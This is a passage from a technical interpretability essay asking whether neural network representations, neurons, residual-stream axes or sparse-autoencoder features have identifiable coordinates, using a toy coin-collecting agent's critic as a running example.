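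For example, suppose the coin agent's policy uses two coordinates, the coin's visibility $z_1$ and the wall's visibility $z_2$. Its output vectors are (2, 0) for jumping, (0, 1) for running and (0, 0) for waiting. The log-probability of jumping minus that of waiting is then $2z_1$, and the log-probability of running minus that of waiting is $z_2$. A network with the coordinates $s = z_1 + z_2$ and $d = z_1 - z_2$ gives the same probabilities if its output vectors are (1, 1), (½, −½) and (0, 0). But no network of this form can give those probabilities with the coordinates $z_1 + z_2^2$ and $z_2$, because no weighted sum of those two equals $2z_1$.

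This narrows the coordinates much further than the pictures alone, which allowed almost any smooth distortion. But the coordinates can still differ by a linear change, which keeps a linear value head additive while changing its weights. The two networks can choose the same actions and predict the same rewards while one value head has the weights 3 and 2 and the other 2.5 and 0.5. Fitting new heads doesn't help to choose between them, because the best-fitting linear head makes the same predictions from either of two linearly related representations, as *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves.

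### Directions that don't affect the output

In *All or None* (2024), Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues drop the diversity condition and allow the two networks to have different numbers of coordinates. They prove that two next-word predictors give the same probabilities exactly when a linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect those probabilities. The other parts can differ in any way.

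For instance, if the coin agent could only jump or wait, its policy would not depend on $z_2$. A second network could then have $z_2^3$ in place of $z_2$ without changing any action probability, but no linear value head on that network could compute $5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$. Many agents probably have directions that their outputs don't constrain. With 15 actions and 256 activations, the policy gives 14 independent log-probability differences and the critic adds one value estimate, so the outputs constrain at most 15 of the 256 directions.

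Marconato and colleagues give conditions under which certain linear properties hold either in all networks that assign the same probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that a linear function of a text's representation predicts how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" So a model's predictions can determine whether a linear probe finds a feature, but not whether the feature has its own coordinate, because a linear map can remove that coordinate without changing the predictions.

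### Nearly equal outputs

The theorem assumes identical probabilities, and two training runs never quite achieve that. Roeder and colleagues therefore measured how similar real representations are, using the mean canonical correlation. This measure pairs up the linear combinations of two representations that correlate most strongly and averages the correlations, so it equals 1 if each representation is a linear map of the other. In a small simulation with 18 classes and two coordinates, it rose to its maximum during training. They also compared four versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, after reducing each representation to its main directions of variation. The last layers were much more similar than three earlier layers, as one would expect, since the theorem covers only the last layer. (The four versions differ in size, so it doesn't strictly apply to them.)

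However, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations if we measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that ordinary training on labels reduces. The proof above does not carry over because it uses differences of log-probabilities for all answers, including very unlikely ones. Suppose one network gives the answer "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a picture of a cat, another gives it one in a billion, and both put the rest on "cat". The log-probabilities of "spaceship" differ by 6.9, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000006.

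Nielsen and colleagues constructed two networks whose predictions can be made nearly identical while their representations remain dissimilar. In the first network, the representations of inputs with the same answer cluster around that answer's output vector. The second network has the same clusters in a different arrangement. As the output vectors get longer, both networks assign more probability to the same answers, so the KL divergence between their predictions shrinks, but the clusters don't move. When the length grew from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001.

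A similar rearrangement appeared in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55. This shows that networks with almost equal losses can have different representations. It doesn't show the same for networks whose predictions are nearly identical, because the KL divergence between these two runs was about 1.1, which isn't small. Two dimensions also leave very little room for ten classes. In other experiments, on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

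This matters for agents because a well-trained policy often puts almost all its probability on one action. The log-probabilities of the actions it never takes can then vary almost freely, and the theorem depends on those log-probabilities.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of closeness that does work. Let $D^2$ be the average squared distance between the two networks' lists of logits, each shifted to have mean zero. Then

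$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{D^2}{n\,\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first network's logits in the weakest of the $n$ directions along which they vary. A small KL divergence also limits $D^2$, but only after multiplication by $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a lower limit on the probability of every answer. With 50,000 possible words, this factor is at least 23 million.

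They tested the difference by training student networks to imitate a teacher's outputs on pictures of birds. A linear probe could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representation. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence classified the birds well, but a linear probe recovered the attributes from them only slightly better than chance. Other students were trained to match the teacher's logits, using an error measure less sensitive to large differences, and the probe's accuracy on them was 17 percentage points lower than on the teacher.

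For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues prove that training nearly determines the representation up to rotations, reflections and shifts, provided that it determines the outputs and that the rest of the network hardly stretches or squeezes distances. They suggest removing the remaining rotation with independent component analysis (ICA). Between two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mismatch was 0.219 of the representation's diameter when only reordering the coordinates was allowed, and 0.150 when rotation was allowed too. Applying ICA to each run and then reordering gave 0.202, about a quarter of the improvement that rotation gives. For two image classifiers, the share was 40%. ICA therefore makes the choice of axes partly reproducible, but axes that recur in every run needn't match anything the agent values.

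### One reward

A critic has a single output, so if two critics always output the same value, that gives only one equation for $n$ coordinates. As we saw with linear heads, this fixes $V$ but leaves the other dimensions undetermined. Adding more sources of reward to the game doesn't change this. If a coin gives a reward of 10 and a gem gives 5, a critic that learns the total still has to predict only one number.

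Training may even remove the other dimensions. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports that when a network learns to predict $t$ numbers, its last-layer activations tend to collapse onto $t$ directions, or onto one direction if it predicts a single number. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same in several layers below the last. In one of their networks, which estimated people's ages from photographs, the activations in the collapsed layers varied almost entirely along a single direction. The effect requires weight decay, a penalty on large weights, plausibly because activity in the unused directions needs larger weights and doesn't improve the prediction.

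In a fully collapsed critic, each term of the value head is a fixed share of the estimate above its baseline. Suppose the coin critic has a baseline of 5 and two activations left, which supply 60% and 40% of the rest. A picture with only the coin has $V = 8$, so the terms are 1.8 and 1.2. A picture with only the wall has $V = 7$, so the terms are 1.2 and 0.8. Both terms respond to coins and walls in the ratio 3 to 2, so neither isolates the coin or the wall. The two objects may still have separate representations in earlier layers, whose activations needn't contribute additively to $V$.

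These experiments used fixed targets, but a critic's targets change as the agent learns. Many agents also share one encoder between the critic and the policy, and the policy needs more than one direction. So we should expect the full collapse mainly in critics with their own encoder.

### Many rewards

Suppose one encoder feeds several value heads, each trained on a different reward, with $V_t = w_t \cdot z$ for reward $t$ (leaving out constants). If $n$ of the weight vectors are linearly independent and the activations vary in all $n$ directions, the value estimates determine the representation up to an invertible linear map, by the same argument as for log-probabilities. The rewards have to differ in substance, because ten rewards that always rise and fall together would count as one. Similarly, Rangamani and Unal trained networks to predict four closely related measurements of a program's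 running time, and report that collapsed networks learn the number of independent targets, not the number of outputs.

More rewards of this kind can't remove the linear map, because every head can compensate for it. Lachapelle and colleagues found a way to remove it when each task depends on only a few of the latent coordinates. Suppose there are three, for the coin ($z_1$), the wall ($z_2$) and a monster ($z_3$), and each reward depends on two of them. Compare the true coordinates with a mixed set in which $y_1 = z_1 + z_2$ replaces $z_1$, while $y_2 = z_2$ and $y_3 = z_3$:

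| Reward depends on | True coordinates | Mixed coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| coin and wall | $3z_1 + 2z_2$ | $3y_1 - y_2$ |
| coin and monster | $3z_1 - 4z_3$ | $3y_1 - 3y_2 - 4y_3$ |
| wall and monster | $2z_2 - 4z_3$ | $2y_2 - 4y_3$ |

Both sets of coordinates give the same values, but the coin-and-monster head needs three nonzero weights in the mixed coordinates and only two in the true ones. Training that requires the heads to have no more nonzero weights than they do in the true coordinates therefore rules out the mixed set.

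Lachapelle and colleagues prove that in general this identifies the coordinates up to reordering and rescaling. The tasks must be linear in the latent coordinates, and the theorem assumes infinitely many of them. Its other main conditions are these:

- The latent coordinates must vary in $n$ independent directions across the inputs. They may be correlated, but if the coin and the wall always appear together, no collection of rewards can separate them.
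- The tasks' weight vectors must also span $n$ independent directions.
- Among tasks that use the same coordinates, the weights must vary continuously. If every coin-and-wall task weighted the two equally, the mixed coordinate $z_1 + z_2$ would need one weight where the true coordinates need two.
- For each coordinate, the tasks that ignore it must between them use all the others. The three kinds of reward in the table satisfy this. If the only kinds were "coin and wall" and "monster", the tasks that ignore the coin would ignore the wall too, and we could mix the coin and the wall freely.

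The result follows from the last two conditions by counting weights. Let $z = Ky$, where $z$ are the true coordinates and $y$ are the learned ones. A task that uses a set $S$ of true coordinates gives weight to $y_j$ whenever column $j$ of $K$ has a nonzero entry in a row belonging to $S$, because continuously varying weights almost never cancel. Since $K$ is invertible, we can number the learned coordinates so that its diagonal has no zeros. Every task then needs at least as many weights as $S$ has members, and more if any column from outside $S$ has a nonzero entry in those rows. So if a task does not use true coordinate $j$, column $j$ must be zero in every row the task does use. By the last condition, such tasks together use every row except $j$, so $K$ only rescales the renumbered coordinates.

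Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated pictures of simple objects with known factors. Each task's labels were a weighted sum of a few factors, plus noise. Penalising the number of nonzero weights makes the optimisation intractable, so they penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. For suitable penalty strengths, the learned coordinates matched the true factors well, even when the factors were strongly correlated. A version that penalised squared weights, which doesn't favour zeros, recovered the factors only up to a linear map. Applying ICA to its output helped, but the result was poor when the factors were strongly correlated. The experiment doesn't show how to choose the penalty strength when the factors are unknown, because a model can fit new data well even if its coordinates mix the factors.

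### Human judges as tasks

The different tasks can also come from different people. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models, networks that learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers, by treating each judge as a task. If one judge's scores depend on latent coordinates 1 to 4 and another's on 3 to 5, the two share coordinates 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues prove that, under conditions adapted from the sparse-task theorem, one can recover the shared coordinates as a group, though not individually.

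Interpreting the shared group as what people really want requires assuming that every judge cares about all the intended qualities and that no irrelevant quality sways every judge. If every judge preferred longer answers, length would be counted among the intended qualities. The experiments don't test this theorem, because they cover a different case in which the irrelevant quality is already known.

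### What it would take for the coin agent

Training the coin agent's critic on a single reward doesn't favour separate coordinates for the coin and the wall. Adding rewards wouldn't be enough, because the coin and the wall always appear together in the training levels. A designer would have to build levels that separate them and set many tasks, some of which reward or penalise one object and ignore the other. Each reward would need its own value head, and training would have to penalise heads that use many coordinates. The weights in a head would then mean the same thing after retraining, except that the coordinates' order and units could change.

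Even so, the designer's choice of tasks would determine the coordinates. If every reward in the collection depended on the agent's distances to the coin, the wall and the monster, the method would recover those distances, and the encoder could discard the positions. Those coordinates would suit the critic that responds only to the distance to the coin.

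## Does a network single out its own neurons as a basis?

Even when a network's outputs constrain its latent coordinates, they usually still allow a linear change of coordinates. But the network stores its representation as a particular list of numbers, one per neuron, and anyone who reads a value head weight by weight relies on that list. A basis is privileged if the network's architecture or training treats it differently from its rotations. We can test whether the architecture privileges the neuron basis by looking for ways to rewrite the weights that change the coordinates but not the function the network computes.

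### Layers of ReLU units

Many layers end with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. It acts on each neuron separately. Let $h = (h_1, h_2)$ be the inputs to the ReLUs of two neurons, and compare two matrices:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$S$ swaps the neurons and multiplies them by 2 and 3. For $h = (1, -2)$, applying $S$ first gives $(-4, 3)$, which the ReLUs turn into $(0, 3)$. Applying the ReLUs first gives $(1, 0)$, which $S$ also turns into $(0, 3)$. The order doesn't matter, so we can build $S$ into this layer's weights and its inverse into the next layer's weights without changing any output.

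$M$ is a 45-degree turn combined with a stretch. The points $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -2)$ both become $(1, 0)$ after the ReLUs, because a ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. If we apply $M$ first, they become $(2, 0)$ and $(3, -1)$, and the ReLUs then give $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. The next layer would have to map both of these back to $(1, 0)$, and no invertible matrix can do that.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, prove that a ReLU layer allows only matrices like $S$, which reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. A layer with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, allows only reordering, and a layer with no nonlinearity allows any invertible matrix. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that the matrices allowed for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also reorder the neurons and rescale each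 one separately.

When a value head reads a ReLU layer, rescaling a neuron by a positive factor can change the size of its weight but not the sign, and its term in the head's sum, weight times activation, stays the same. Reordering the neurons changes only the order of the terms.

There is a gap in this protection, because a ReLU does nothing to a neuron whose input is never negative. Suppose the coin and wall neurons always receive inputs between 0 and 1. Then $p = z_1 + z_2$ and $q = 1 + z_1 - z_2$ are never negative either, and

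$$5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2 = 4.5 + 2.5p + 0.5q.$$

A network with the neurons $p$ and $q$ gives the same estimate for every picture. The ReLU fixes the axes only if the neurons are sometimes off, just as a kink in a value function fixes an axis only if the data reach the kink.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer, froze it together with everything before it, and retrained the later layers. Randomly rotating the layer reduced accuracy significantly more than randomly reordering and rescaling its neurons.

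Another experiment joined the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of another trained from a different seed. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10% when the connection could only reorder and rescale neurons. Accuracy was higher when the connection could apply any linear map, so the two classifiers' neurons were not simply reordered copies of each other. The architecture determines which directions are a network's axes, but retraining can still produce different neurons.

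### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a second kind of coordinate. Its layers read from and add to a shared vector, the residual stream. One type of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, does this through a set of neurons with a nonlinearity:

$$r' = r + W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,r).$$

Here $r$ is the stream before the layer and $r'$ the stream after it. Nothing in this formula acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time. If $Q$ is a rotation, we can replace $r$ by $Qr$, $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new input weights then undo the rotation, and the new output weights apply it again to the layer's output.

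For an example with two coordinates, let both weight matrices be the identity, so that $r' = r + \text{ReLU}(r)$, and let

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the stream is $(2, -1)$, the neurons output $(2, 0)$ and the new stream is $(4, -1)$. In the rotated network, the stream starts as $Q(2, -1) = (2, 1)$. The layer multiplies this by $Q^\top$, which gives $(2, -1)$, so the neurons output $(2, 0)$ as before. The layer then adds $Q(2, 0) = (1.2, 1.6)$, and the new stream is $(3.2, 2.6)$, which is $Q(4, -1)$.

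The neurons did exactly the same thing in both networks, but the stream's coordinates changed. A value head with weights 3 and 2 on the original stream has terms 12 and $-2$, which total 10. The matching head on the rotated stream has weights 0.2 and 3.6 and terms 0.64 and 9.36, which also total 10. So the second coordinate seems to lower the value in the original stream but to account for nearly all of it in the rotated one.

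The first neuron contributes the same amount to the linear head's output before and after the rotation. It adds $(2, 0)$ to the original stream, which contributes $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, and $(1.2, 1.6)$ to the rotated stream, which contributes $0.2 \cdot 1.2 + 3.6 \cdot 1.6 = 6$. In general, a neuron with activation $a_j$ and fixed output vector $d_j$ adds $a_j d_j$ to the stream. A linear head with weights $w$ turns this into $a_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$, and the dot product stays the same when $w$ and $d_j$ rotate together.

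The rotation has to be the same for the whole stream because the layers add their outputs to one vector. Godfrey and colleagues make this requirement explicit for networks with such connections. Many models, including Llama, also divide the stream by its overall size before a layer reads it. A rotation preserves that size, but most other linear maps don't. (The learned scaling factors for individual channels are no obstacle, since one can move them into the next layer's weights.)

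Transformers have a similar freedom inside each attention head, the part that determines which earlier words the model uses. A head compares two words by multiplying one's stream vector by a query matrix $W_Q$ and the other's by a key matrix $W_K$, then taking the dot product. The comparison depends on the matrices only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so applying the same rotation to both leaves it unchanged.

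### How the optimiser can prefer axes

Two networks can compute the same function and still learn differently. An optimiser turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. Plain gradient descent steps in proportion to the gradient, so if we rotate the weights, its steps rotate with them. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, keeps running averages of each gradient entry and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second.

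Squaring the entries doesn't commute with rotation. The gradient $(5, 0)$ has the squares $(25, 0)$, which $Q$ turns into $(15, 20)$. If we rotate first, the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the squares are $(9, 16)$. Adam's first step reduces each nonzero entry to its sign, up to the step size, so it goes along $(1, 0)$ in the original network and along $(1, 1)$ in the rotated one. Rotating the original step would give the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead.

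Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, measured how much Adam depends on the default parameter axes by giving it randomly rotated gradients and rotating its steps back. A single rotation across all the parameters slowed training by 16% for a small GPT-2 and by 96% for an image transformer. Other rotations, computed from the gradients, sped up GPT-2's training, so the default axes suit Adam better than random ones but aren't the best possible.

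The choice of axes also affects which solution Adam finds. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied models whose loss depends only on the product of two learned matrices, as with queries and keys. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and scalar-Adam (a version of Adam that uses a single scale for all entries) keep equivalent starting points equivalent throughout training. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor do not, because they treat individual entries nonlinearly.

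Singh had all nine optimisers reconstruct a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 (every row is a combination of the same three rows) from measurements that infinitely many matrices fit. All nine fit the measurements, but the four that respect rotations came closer to the hidden matrix. Their worst run had a relative error of 0.313, compared with 0.337 for the best run of the other five. At larger sizes, signum and Shampoo no longer followed this pattern.

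Adam's average error was 0.570, compared with 0.201 for scalar-Adam. A rotation-equivariant variant of Adam that keeps a separate scale for each row had an error of 0.461, so Singh attributes about 30% of the gap to Adam's broken rotational symmetry and the rest to its unequal step sizes.

The clearest demonstration uses twins, two small transformers that start out computing the same function. Singh rotated the query and key matrices of each head in one twin, then trained both to add numbers modulo 47, with the same data in the same order. With Adam, after one step the twins' outputs differed about ten thousand times as much as those of a control pair with a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56% of their size. Rotating the query and key matrices together doesn't change this product, so the twins had learned different comparisons, not just different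 descriptions of the same one. Twins trained with plain gradient descent or scalar-Adam stayed as close as their control pairs.

These experiments show that Adam's result depends on the axes, but not that what the network learns lies along them. Earlier work found a clear case of such alignment in many language models, where a few channels of the residual stream have activations far larger than all the others. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traced these outlier channels to the optimiser. Kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are, is about 3 for a bell curve. It was 140 in a model trained with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent. When the optimiser worked with rotated gradients, the outliers disappeared and the model performed as well as before.

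The same channels stand out whatever the input text, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. Someone searching the stream for its most important coordinates would find these channels first.

### Do the stream's axes recur?

If training gives the stream's axes some significance, separately trained networks might have matching axes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They recorded each model's activations for 627 sentences, matched every coordinate of one model with the best-correlated single coordinate of another, and measured the correlation on sentences not used for the matching. Then they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the test.

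The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs. For two copies of one model trained from different seeds, the correlation with the original axes was 0.30, and rotation lowered it by a similar amount. The original axes also matched recordings of human brain activity slightly better than random axes did, and lined up better with features such as grammatical correctness and the emotional tone of words. But an optimised rotation did better than the original axes in nearly every comparison, and de Varda and colleagues call the original axes "partially canonical".

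*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) suggests that the stream has a great deal of freedom. In the 12-layer transformers Oskin trained, the last step scores each possible next word along a fixed direction. Most of the layers write at nearly right angles to the eventual answer's direction, and the answer appears only in the last few layers. When Oskin aligned two models from different seeds by these scoring directions, the directions in which they represent concepts in the earlier layers were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be.

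In a further experiment, Oskin drew a basis at random before training and penalized correlations between the earlier layers' activations along its axes. The models adopted that basis with no change in quality. The models were small and all of one design, but the result makes it hard to argue that language itself requires a particular set of axes in the stream.

Oskin's finding is compatible with the small advantage of 0.02, because training may push some features towards the stream's axes without determining where most of them lie. This preference is too weak to justify interpreting the individual weights of a value head on the stream.

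### The debate about neurons

The neurons inside an MLP are different, because the nonlinearity already singles them out, but they may still not mean anything to us. For years, the usual view was that most of them don't. Researchers had found polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores extra features in overlapping combinations of them. This idea led many researchers to look for features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of in individual neurons.

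The debate reopened in October 2026 with Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. It estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

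Cammarata attributes much of the apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts to detect cases related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only at the end of this process might think its triggers were unrelated.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, the neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one thing or several depending on how strict the standard is.

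Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token (a piece of text) to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off.

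Such results must be compared with arbitrary directions to show that neurons are special, and Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do. For the pruning result, a rough calculation suggests what this comparison would show. If any list of 4,096 activations is rotated at random, the largest 7.8% of the new numbers will hold only about 38% of the total squared size, so discarding the rest removes most of the vector. The same pruning in a random basis would therefore probably do much more damage than 2.9%.

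Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons output instead of what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

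Because of the words "at once", a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without counting towards the 1%. A value head would still multiply both contributions by the same weight.

Neurons are also useful in practice. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

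Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between neurons and other bases in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of internal units that can reproduce a behaviour while every other unit is held at its average activation. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons reproduced it almost perfectly, and circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features.

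Arora and colleagues also tried the coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector that the neurons add to the stream. Circuits built from these coordinates needed about 100 times as many units. The output is a linear function of the neurons' activations and adds no information, so the change of coordinates alone made the description much longer. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately but not on the coordinates of the output. To close the remaining gap with SAE features, they also needed a better attribution method than earlier work had used.

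A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of the learned features were single neurons of the original MLP. The rest varied between training seeds, a problem that SAEs share, but included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. So the neurons may be a good basis but not a complete list of what the network represents.

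*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a similar tendency in small MLPs trained on clustered data. Many neurons specialised in one cluster, and a substantial share of these responded mainly to inputs from that cluster.

### Does the picture hold in larger models?

The pruning figure of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each model must keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed per token rose in every family:

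| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also has a shared expert that processes every token, and they kept all of its neurons. Including these raises the share of active neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them.

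The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, since an expert's neurons only process the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has run this test on the model from the Goodfire study, whose routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

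This counts against the hope that a short list of neurons explains what a large model does. It is only weak evidence against each neuron being meaningful, because 286,000 neurons could all have clear functions. The replication measures sparsity and doesn't test the 90% estimate. It is also unclear how far any of this extends to the leading companies' own models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that outsiders can't check models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

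Explaining a value head requires less than a full explanation of the network, since the head's input comes from only one layer. If that layer has 256 neurons, the head's output is a sum of at most 256 terms, however many neurons helped to compute them.

### Three senses of "privileged"

People who disagree about privileged bases often have different properties in mind. One is that the architecture allows few changes of coordinates, as a ReLU layer does. Another is that the optimiser tends to place something along the basis's axes, as Adam does with the outlier channels. A third is that each coordinate tracks something people can recognise.

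None of these guarantees the others. The architecture gives a ReLU layer a preferred basis even when its weights are random. Training produces the outlier channels, which apparently mean nothing. Conversely, de Varda and colleagues cite work that found a direction representing whether a statement is true in the residual stream, where the architecture gives no axes special status.

Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in image classifiers respond to a recognisable visual concept, before and after rotating the representation. Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units in a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU acts on the layer in question, but not in a modified ResNet-50 and another network that both lack that ReLU. This suggests that the nonlinearity helps to make neurons meaningful, probably because a feature with its own neuron can switch on and off without affecting other features.

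Before we read a value term from a neuron, we need to show that the architecture singles out neurons as a basis, because this makes the division into terms a property of the network rather than a choice by the person describing it. In a ReLU critic, the term of a neuron that is sometimes off stays the same under every allowed rewriting of the weights. In a transformer, we can use the neuron's direct contribution $a_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$, which doesn't depend on the axes of the residual stream but leaves out the neuron's influence on later layers.

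Training doesn't have to favor the neuron basis for us to read one given network. It would matter if we wanted the same reading to hold after retraining, but even then, the outlier channels show that an axis can reappear after retraining and still have no meaning.

Meaning is necessary because a well-defined term can still cover several things. Suppose the coin critic has a single neuron,

$$a = \text{ReLU}(3z_1 + 2z_2), \qquad V = 5 + a.$$

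The architecture allows no change to this neuron except rescaling, and $V$ has only one term, but that term responds to both the coin and the wall.

The tests of meaning from the debate might not reveal the problem. In the training levels, the coin and the wall always appear together, so a person or a model looking at the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly would probably describe it as "end of the level". By Cammarata's standard the neuron would have one main job, and the description would predict its activations well. Only a picture with just the coin or just the wall could show that the neuron combines two things.

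## Do sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features?

A neuron can respond to both the coin and the wall, and a network may represent each of them along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find such directions. If every SAE trained on a critic's activations found the same directions, those directions would be a natural choice of coordinates for listing what the critic values.

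### How an SAE works

Let $x$ be the list of $N$ activations at one layer. The SAE turns it into a longer list $z$ of $K$ feature activations, called the code, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the code:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b'.$$

The first formula is the encoder. The rule $\sigma$ sets most entries of the code to zero. In the common TopK design, it keeps only the $k$ largest entries, while older designs penalize the total activation. The columns $d_1, \dots, d_K$ of $D$ are directions of length 1 that together form the dictionary. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.

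Dictionaries are often much larger than the layer they describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on a GPT-2 layer with 768 activations. About 40 features were active at a time.

If a linear value head $V = w \cdot x + c$ reads the same layer, the SAE splits its output into new terms:

$$V = \text{constant} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

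Each active feature contributes its activation times the weight $w \cdot d_i$. The last term comes from what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Training makes $x - \hat{x}$ small but doesn't use $w$, so a small error in the activations can still cause a large error in the value.

### What sparsity adds

Reconstruction alone doesn't determine the feature directions, because the dictionary can compensate for any invertible linear change of the code, just as a linear value head can. But most of these changes give the code more nonzero entries, so limiting the number of active features rules them out.

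Suppose each picture in a new set of levels shows the coin or the wall, but not both, at varying distances. Each point $(z_1, z_2)$ then lies on one of the two axes, so one direction is enough to describe it, whereas the coordinates $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ would require two directions. An SAE with two features, only one of which can be active at a time, must therefore use the coin and wall axes to reconstruct every point. In the original training levels, the coin and the wall appear together and the points lie along the diagonal, so the sparsest description is a single "coin and wall" feature.

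When the dictionary has more directions than the layer has activations, the same point can have several codes even if we know the dictionary. The classical safeguard is the restricted isometry property, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

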